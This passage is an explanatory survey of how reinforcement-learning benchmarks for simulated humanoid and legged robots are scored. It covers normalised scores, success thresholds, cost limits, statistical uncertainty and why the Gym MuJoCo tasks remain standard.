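The fast controller loses its lead under the bounded reward because speed above the target adds nothing to its return, while each fall still lowers that return by 750 points.

The results also depend on where the designer sets the cutoffs. With a threshold of 875, only the slow controller would pass. If a successful trial had to cover 40 metres, the fast controller would still succeed in 80% of trials, but the slow one never would.

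A threshold can also apply to each episode instead of the average. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) describes HumanoidBench's thresholds this way. The fast controller would then pass in 80% of episodes and the slow one in all of them, so the two would no longer tie.

### Normalising by the success threshold

HumanoidBench's thresholds range from a few hundred points to 12,000, so an average of raw returns would depend mostly on the tasks with the largest scales. Many papers therefore convert each return to

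normalised score = (return − random return) / (threshold − random return)

The random return is the return of a policy that acts at random. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures it over 10 episodes for each of 10 seeds. A score of 0 matches the random return, and a score of 1 matches the threshold.

Subtracting the random return makes little difference for walking, where that return is about 2 points. It matters for crawling, where *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* lists a random return of 273 and a threshold of 700. Dividing by the threshold alone would give a robot that moved at random a score of 0.39.

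Normalised scores can exceed 1. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) reports that with its planning method, EZ-IGP, the robot with hands averages 924 points on walking, a normalised score of 1.32. The highest possible return is 1,000, or 1.43. A robot can raise its score from 1 towards 1.43 by walking faster, staying up for longer, improving its posture or using less effort. Limping, dragging a foot or waving its arms lowers its score only if it affects one of those quantities, and even a sprint could score close to 1.43.

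EZ-M, the method EZ-IGP builds on, averages 923 on walking, almost the same as EZ-IGP. But in a comparison on three humanoid tasks, EZ-M's actions changed much more from one step to the next than EZ-IGP's, which can make a robot jitter. The walking reward has no term that depends on how abruptly actions change, so the two methods could earn equal returns even if their walks differed in this way.

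Some papers describe the thresholds misleadingly. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) lists them as optimal scores, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the returns of an optimal policy. An optimal walker would earn close to 1,000 points, but the threshold is 700. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* also says that normalising is meant to keep returns between 0 and 1, but the normalised return exceeds 1 when a robot beats the threshold.

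The constants can also differ between papers. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* uses a crawling threshold of 800 instead of 700. One of the methods it tests averages 741 points, which gives a normalised score of 0.89 with the higher threshold and 1.10 with the lower one, so the method passes only with the lower threshold.

For reaching, the same paper lists a random return of −50.024, while *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* lists −5024, probably because of a lost decimal point. If the latter paper's calculations also used −5024, a return of 5,000 would have a normalized score of 0.59 instead of 0.42.

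An average of normalised scores can also hide failures, because a high score on an easy task makes up for a low one elsewhere. EZ-IGP's average returns pass six of 14 thresholds, and EZ-M's pass five. Their average normalised scores are 0.79 and 0.75. Capping each task's score at 1 would lower these averages to 0.69 and 0.68, so much of EZ-IGP's lead comes from scores above the thresholds.

### What a yes-or-no condition leaves out

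A yes-or-no condition avoids these problems of scale. Lin, Mandlekar and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidMimicGen*, present nine tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, each with its own condition. The robot has to:

- lift a box from the floor to a target height;
- lift a box from a table to a target height;
- press a button on an industrial panel;
- push a shelving cart into a marked zone;
- lift a drill from a table to a target height;
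- move a drill from one table to another;
- move a box from a table to a shelf;
- pull a drill out of a holder and lift it;
- walk round a shelf that blocks the way, then lift a drill.

A reader can understand a success rate on these tasks without knowing any reward formula. The policies learn by imitating demonstrations, without rewards. Lin and colleagues' method takes one human demonstration per task and generates 1,000 more by adapting the movements to new object positions. Policies trained on these succeeded in 89% of trials on average, compared with 48% for policies trained on 100 human demonstrations.

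However, the conditions are a poor measure of how the robot walks. A separate controller, trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, moves the legs, and the policy only gives that controller a walking speed, a turning rate and a torso height. When Lin and colleagues removed the legs and let the G1 float, the average success rate was 90%, almost the same as before. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the robot can put its body in the right place and handle objects from there.

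The similar averages also hide large differences between tasks. Without legs, success at pushing the cart fell from 100% to 53%, while success at moving a box to a shelf rose from 53% to 100%.

A success rate also gives little information about hard tasks. On the task with the blocked path, neither the policies trained on 100 human demonstrations nor those trained on demonstrations generated by an older method ever succeeded. One group may have reached the drill and dropped it while the other never got past the shelf, but both score 0%. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that stays frozen throughout.

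A robot can exploit a success condition by meeting it without doing the task as intended. If the program checks only whether a drill reaches a certain height, a robot could toss it up and let it fall. Counting baskets in HumanoidBench would give full credit to the robot that scored by letting the ball bounce off its torso. Designers can add requirements, such as holding the drill still for two seconds, but each one is another condition that a robot could exploit.

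Partial credit gives more detail than a success rate alone. In tests on a real G1 robot, Lin and colleagues awarded 0.5 for lifting a box, 0.25 for walking to a cart and 0.25 for placing the box on it. But an average of 0.5 could come from a robot that always lifts the box and never walks, or from one that completes the whole task half the time and otherwise does nothing. Reporting how often the robot completed each stage would distinguish the two.

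### Separate scores for the task and the movement

A benchmark can report the quality of a movement separately, as Schumacher and colleagues did with their match to human gait. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built locomotion and navigation tasks in which each step produces both a reward and a cost. The cost measures something the body should avoid. For example, a humanoid incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or rises above a certain height. A many-legged body called Spider incurs one when a restricted leg touches the ground, and each of the three difficulty levels restricts another leg.

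A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among those whose average cost stays below 25 per episode. A high reward can't make up for a high cost, as it could if the designers combined the two into one score. Tomilin and colleagues publish both numbers, so other researchers can apply a stricter limit. None of the seven safety methods they tested was best on every task.

An agent can still operate just under the cost limit. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, a humanoid can speed on 24 steps of every episode and count as safe. Speeding on 480 steps in one episode out of 20 would give the same average cost. The share of episodes above the cost limit would distinguish the two cases.

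These costs cover only particular faults. A humanoid that obeys the speed limit can still limp, because the speed task has no cost for an uneven gait.

### How many trials are enough?

A success rate from few trials is very uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, tests each policy ten times per task, so if the true rate is near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. A hundred trials reduce this to about 10 points. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 83%, and reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

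Averaging success rates over tasks reduces noise, but may not be enough to resolve small differences. Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network on their nine tasks, with 100 trials per task, and found average success rates of 88.8% and 86.3%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for this 2.5-point difference would extend about 2.6 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

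Reporting only the best of several results also inflates the score. Lin and colleagues tested versions of each policy saved at five points in training and reported the best. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the best of the five would average about 56% over 100 trials each. The EZ-IGP results have a similar bias because they use the highest return that each training run reached. Testing the chosen version again on new trials would remove this bias.

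Comparisons can take fewer trials with graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, gives an example in which establishing a difference takes 80 trials with yes-or-no results and 18 with a continuous score.

Snyder and colleagues designed a test for such scores that lets the experimenter stop early. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one:

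1. The evidence starts at 1.
2. After one trial of each policy, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score). The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on earlier results.
3. If the evidence reaches 20, the experimenter stops and concludes that the new policy is better. This limits the risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion to 5%.

If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the new policy always scored 0.8 against 0.4, each pair of trials would multiply the evidence by 1.2, and 17 pairs would be enough. On robot manipulation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests that fix the number in advance. The method requires scores with fixed limits, so it would suit returns from the Control Suite but not from HalfCheetah. It also can't correct a faulty score. If the reward favours a robot that rolls up the stairs, the test will still rank that robot higher, only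 after fewer trials.

### How many training runs are enough?

Researchers repeat training with different random seeds because more trials of one finished policy don't show what another training run would produce. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they used ten.

Adding seeds narrows a 95% interval most when there are only a few. By the usual formula, if s is the standard deviation between runs, the interval extends 9 × s either side of the average with two seeds, 2.5 × s with three, 1.2 × s with five and 0.7 × s with ten.

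Sferrazza and colleagues used three seeds for HumanoidBench's original baselines, and later papers often do the same. On the hurdle course, EZ-IGP averaged 466 points over three seeds with a standard deviation of 140. By this formula, its true average could lie between about 118 and 814, so the result doesn't show whether the method falls short of the 700-point threshold. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* reports a similarly wide interval for TD-MPC2 on the simpler sitting task, from 268 to 947, where the threshold is 750.

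Running more seeds doesn't compensate for uneven tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that when experimenters try only a few settings, such as learning rates, the results can depend more on those settings than on the seeds. In continuous control, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the amount of tuning even after the best scores had begun to level off. Two laboratories that tune by different amounts could each train with ten seeds, report narrow intervals and still disagree about which algorithm is better.

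## Why the Gym MuJoCo tasks remain standard

When Tassa and colleagues released the Control Suite in January 2018, they called the Gym tasks the de facto benchmark for continuous control. Designers have since introduced bounded rewards, muscle-driven bodies and suites built around real robots, but papers from 2026 still report scores on the older Gym running tasks.

### How widely researchers still use them

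There seems to be no reliable count of how many recent papers use the Gym MuJoCo tasks. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, says "hundreds if not thousands" of papers have used them over the years. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 2,000 reinforcement learning publications and write that researchers often choose an environment for its popularity rather than its suitability. They also describe a shift towards tasks for language models, such as navigating websites and repairing software, so the Gym tasks may be standard within a shrinking part of the field.

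The popularity of the Gymnasium package is a poor measure of how widely its MuJoCo tasks are used. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 9,988 GitHub stars for the package in August 2025, and Star History recorded about 11,500 in March 2026. But only 11 of the 22 built-in environments that Towers and colleagues list use MuJoCo. The others include Blackjack and a lunar lander, and some people install the package only for its programming interface. Download figures would have the same problem.

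Recent papers still use the Gym tasks. *FlashSAC*, from April 2026, reports results on five of the Gym locomotion tasks, and *Vintix II* (2026) uses 11 Gym and Gymnasium control tasks. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* calls the Gym tasks widely used and tests on them alongside the Control Suite and HumanoidBench.

Other researchers have stopped using the Gym tasks, though not always permanently. Lee and colleagues tested SimBa on 51 tasks from the Control Suite, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench, but none from Gym. Kim and colleagues used the Control Suite and two sets of manipulation tasks. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) lists tasks from the Control Suite, MuJoCo Playground and ManiSkill. Four months after SimBa, much the same group presented SimbaV2, which they tested on five Gym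 tasks as well as the three newer suites.

### Published results to compare against

Researchers can compare a new method with many older ones on the Gym tasks without running the older ones themselves. The main comparison in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the SimbaV2 paper, includes 12 methods that update their networks at most twice per simulation step. All 12 have a Gym score, but only eight have one for the Control Suite and six for MyoSuite or HumanoidBench. The scores come from the original publications where possible and otherwise from running the original code.

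Running the six missing methods on the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, with three seeds per task, would take 252 training runs.

Researchers also use older methods to scale Gym scores, because the tasks have no maximum return. The SimbaV2 paper reports each score relative to that of TD3, a popular algorithm from 2018. *FlashSAC* instead uses the score that TD7, an extension of TD3, reaches after 5 million steps. A score of 1 is much harder to reach on the *FlashSAC* scale, because TD7 already averages 1.57 on the SimbaV2 scale after a million steps.

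### Computing time, installation and reviewers

Agents take far longer to train on the newest muscle tasks than on Gym tasks. Kim and colleagues trained an agent from images on a Control Suite task for a million steps in 4.8 hours. The winning soccer controller of MyoChallenge 2025 took 14 days to train, enough time for 70 such runs, or seven tasks with ten seeds each. The comparison is rough because the computers and the amount of practice differed. Gym agents usually learn from a short list of numbers instead of images, which should take even less time.

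A very hard task can also fail to distinguish between standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on the soccer task for 10 million steps with default settings, with and without grouping the muscles. All four versions scored 0%, and none even learned to hold its torso upright. On the Gym tasks, PPO and SAC differ by a factor of about two.

The Gym tasks need little computation, which explains why researchers hesitate to adopt MyoChallenge tasks, but not why they prefer Gym to the Control Suite, which uses the same engine and similarly simple bodies. Convenience may be part of the reason. One command installs Gymnasium with its MuJoCo tasks, and popular training libraries such as Stable Baselines3 work with its interface directly. The Control Suite has its own interface, so users of those libraries need a short adapter program. FlashSAC's developers had to make a similar change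 to the code of Genesis, a newer simulator, before they could use it.

Reviewers probably help keep these tasks standard too, although the evidence is indirect. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that reviewers can judge new work more easily when they know the benchmark, and suggests that familiarity may be one reason Atari games, another old set of tasks, remain so common. An author who expects reviewers to look for HalfCheetah has a reason to include it even if it adds little to the argument. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) observe in *Can we hop in general?* that researchers rarely justify their choice of benchmark.

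### Datasets and benchmarks built on the same bodies

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps instead of practising in the simulator. Each record contains an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation. D4RL, a well-known collection of such data, includes recordings from the Gym runners, and the SimbaV2 paper uses those recordings for its offline tests.

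These datasets make the old bodies hard to replace. If the maintainers gave the Ant a realistic mass, the recorded movements would no longer follow from the recorded actions. An agent could still learn from the old data, but it would learn to control a body that was no longer in the simulator. Someone would have to record new data and rerun every earlier method on it.

Other benchmarks also reuse the Gym bodies. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) combines several of these benchmarks to test how agents cope with disturbances. Its tasks include nine with added safety constraints, twelve in which several agents cooperate to control one body, and mazes for the Ant. A researcher who works on safety or cooperation may therefore use a Gym body simply because the benchmark includes it.

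### Whether TD3 and SAC have solved the tasks

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gym MuJoCo tasks, says that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of them and that researchers need more complex ones. It also calls the simulated bodies unrealistic and dates them to about 2012.

Rewards in the Gym tasks have no upper limit, so no fixed score marks a task as solved. After a million steps, SimbaV2's average score on five Gym tasks is 62% higher than TD3's, so the tasks still separate recent methods from older ones. They also separate some recent methods better than the easier Control Suite tasks do. On 21 of the easier Control Suite tasks, SimbaV2, SimBa, TD-MPC2 and BRO (a version of SAC with a larger network) average between 0.86 and 0.89 of the maximum score. On the Gym tasks, the same four average between 1.04 and 1.62 times TD3's score.

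Some of the spread on Gym may come from agents that simply run faster, since only the Control Suite caps its rewards.

### The case for a cheap, familiar task

Defenders of the old tasks can accept these criticisms. A researcher who develops a learning algorithm usually treats the running cheetah as a stand-in for other problems, so its unrealistic body does no harm if a method that learns faster on it also learns faster elsewhere.

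Castro makes this kind of argument for Atari games, which many researchers consider saturated. Castro concedes that the games might have outlived their usefulness if the goal were only to play them well, but says that academic benchmarks "exist to advance science". Castro and a colleague had argued earlier that carefully designed experiments on much smaller tasks can produce insights that carry over to the full set of games.

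The argument fits the Gym tasks less well. Castro wants benchmarks to be familiar, easy to extend, varied and free of experimenter bias. The Gym tasks are familiar, and their safety and maze versions show that they are easy to extend. But they are less varied than the Atari collection's roughly 60 games, since most of them reward a simple body for moving forward. They are also more open to experimenter bias, because reinforcement learning researchers wrote their rewards, including the Hopper's bonus for staying upright. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy.

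Castro also recommends using benchmarks to study how and why an algorithm works, rather than to claim that it beats others. Most papers use the Gym tasks to make that claim, so defending that use depends on whether the rankings hold on other tasks.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Voelcker and colleagues tested this with a small change, from the Gym Hopper to the Control Suite's hopper. The Control Suite version has one extra joint, a bounded reward and no early termination. They trained SAC and two methods that learn a model of the task, MBPO and ALM, using 30 random seeds.

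The two model-based methods matched or beat SAC on the Gym Hopper, but on the Control Suite's hopper they earned no reward, while SAC struggled. A researcher would therefore have chosen a different algorithm depending on which hopper they used.

Early termination doesn't explain most of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym Hopper, SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, and only MBPO did worse. Using a model doesn't explain the difference either, since TD-MPC2, a model-based method, does well on the Control Suite's version. The original papers for all the methods they tested reported results on the Gym version, so the methods' designers may have chosen settings that suited it.

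Termination did matter for DIAYN, which learns without a task reward and instead rewards an agent for behaviours that a second network can tell apart. On the Gym Hopper, it produced a variety of hops and other movements. On the Control Suite's version, where a fall does not end the episode, the body moved straight into a fixed pose and stayed there, because still poses are easy to tell apart. The variety on the Gym Hopper therefore depended partly on Gym's termination rule.

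The SimbaV2 paper has scores for six methods on every suite, which allows a broader check. The table gives their averages after a million steps. The scales differ, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Method | Gym | Control Suite, 21 easier tasks | Control Suite, dogs and humanoids | MyoSuite | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 1.62 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
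| SimBa | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| BRO | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| SAC | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

In the 15 possible pairings of the six methods, the method with the higher Gym score also scores higher on the dogs and humanoids in 12, on MyoSuite in 11 and on HumanoidBench in 10. On the easier Control Suite tasks it does so in only eight, about what chance would produce, although several scores there are almost equal.

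TD7 accounts for most of the reversals. It ranks second on Gym and last on MyoSuite, a drop too large to be noise. A researcher who relied on the Gym scores would choose TD7 over TD-MPC2, even though TD-MPC2 scores about two and a half times as high on HumanoidBench.

The other four methods, SAC and three that build on it (SimbaV2, SimBa and BRO), rank in the same order in every column. The Gym tasks may therefore be a reasonable test of whether a change to one algorithm helps, but a much weaker test for choosing between different kinds of algorithm. This supports the defence only modestly, because it rests on four methods and some gaps are small. The difference between SimBa and BRO on Gym, for example, is well within the margin of error.

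Rankings also change between benchmarks other than Gym. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared methods on 118 environments from four benchmarks and found that the best existing method on one did not perform as well on another. Castro shows that the ranking of two well-known Atari algorithms can change dramatically with the choice of games. The five Gym running tasks are an especially small and uniform sample, but replacing them with five tasks from another suite would not solve the problem.

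### Scores from different versions

Even comparisons within Gym can go wrong, because researchers use different versions of the tasks. *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning* (2025) tested on version 5, while *FlashSAC* used version 4 a year later. The repairs in version 5 can raise or lower a method's score even if the method learns no better or worse.

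Comparing scores across versions is most likely to mislead when researchers copy old results. Suppose TD3 averages 4,000 points on the version 4 Walker and 4,400 on version 5, where both feet grip equally well. If researchers test a new method on version 5 but compare it with TD3's version 4 score, a method as good as TD3 will appear 10% better. Rerunning TD3 on version 5 would reveal the mistake, but researchers would lose the convenience of using published results.

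Changes outside the task can make the gap much larger. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MMBench, a large collection of tasks that gives every episode a fixed length and disables early termination. If a researcher did this to the Gym Hopper by ignoring the signal that ends an episode, a hopper lying on the floor in version 4 would continue to collect its health bonus and could earn about 1,000 points in an episode, whereas in version 5 it would get no bonus once it had fallen.
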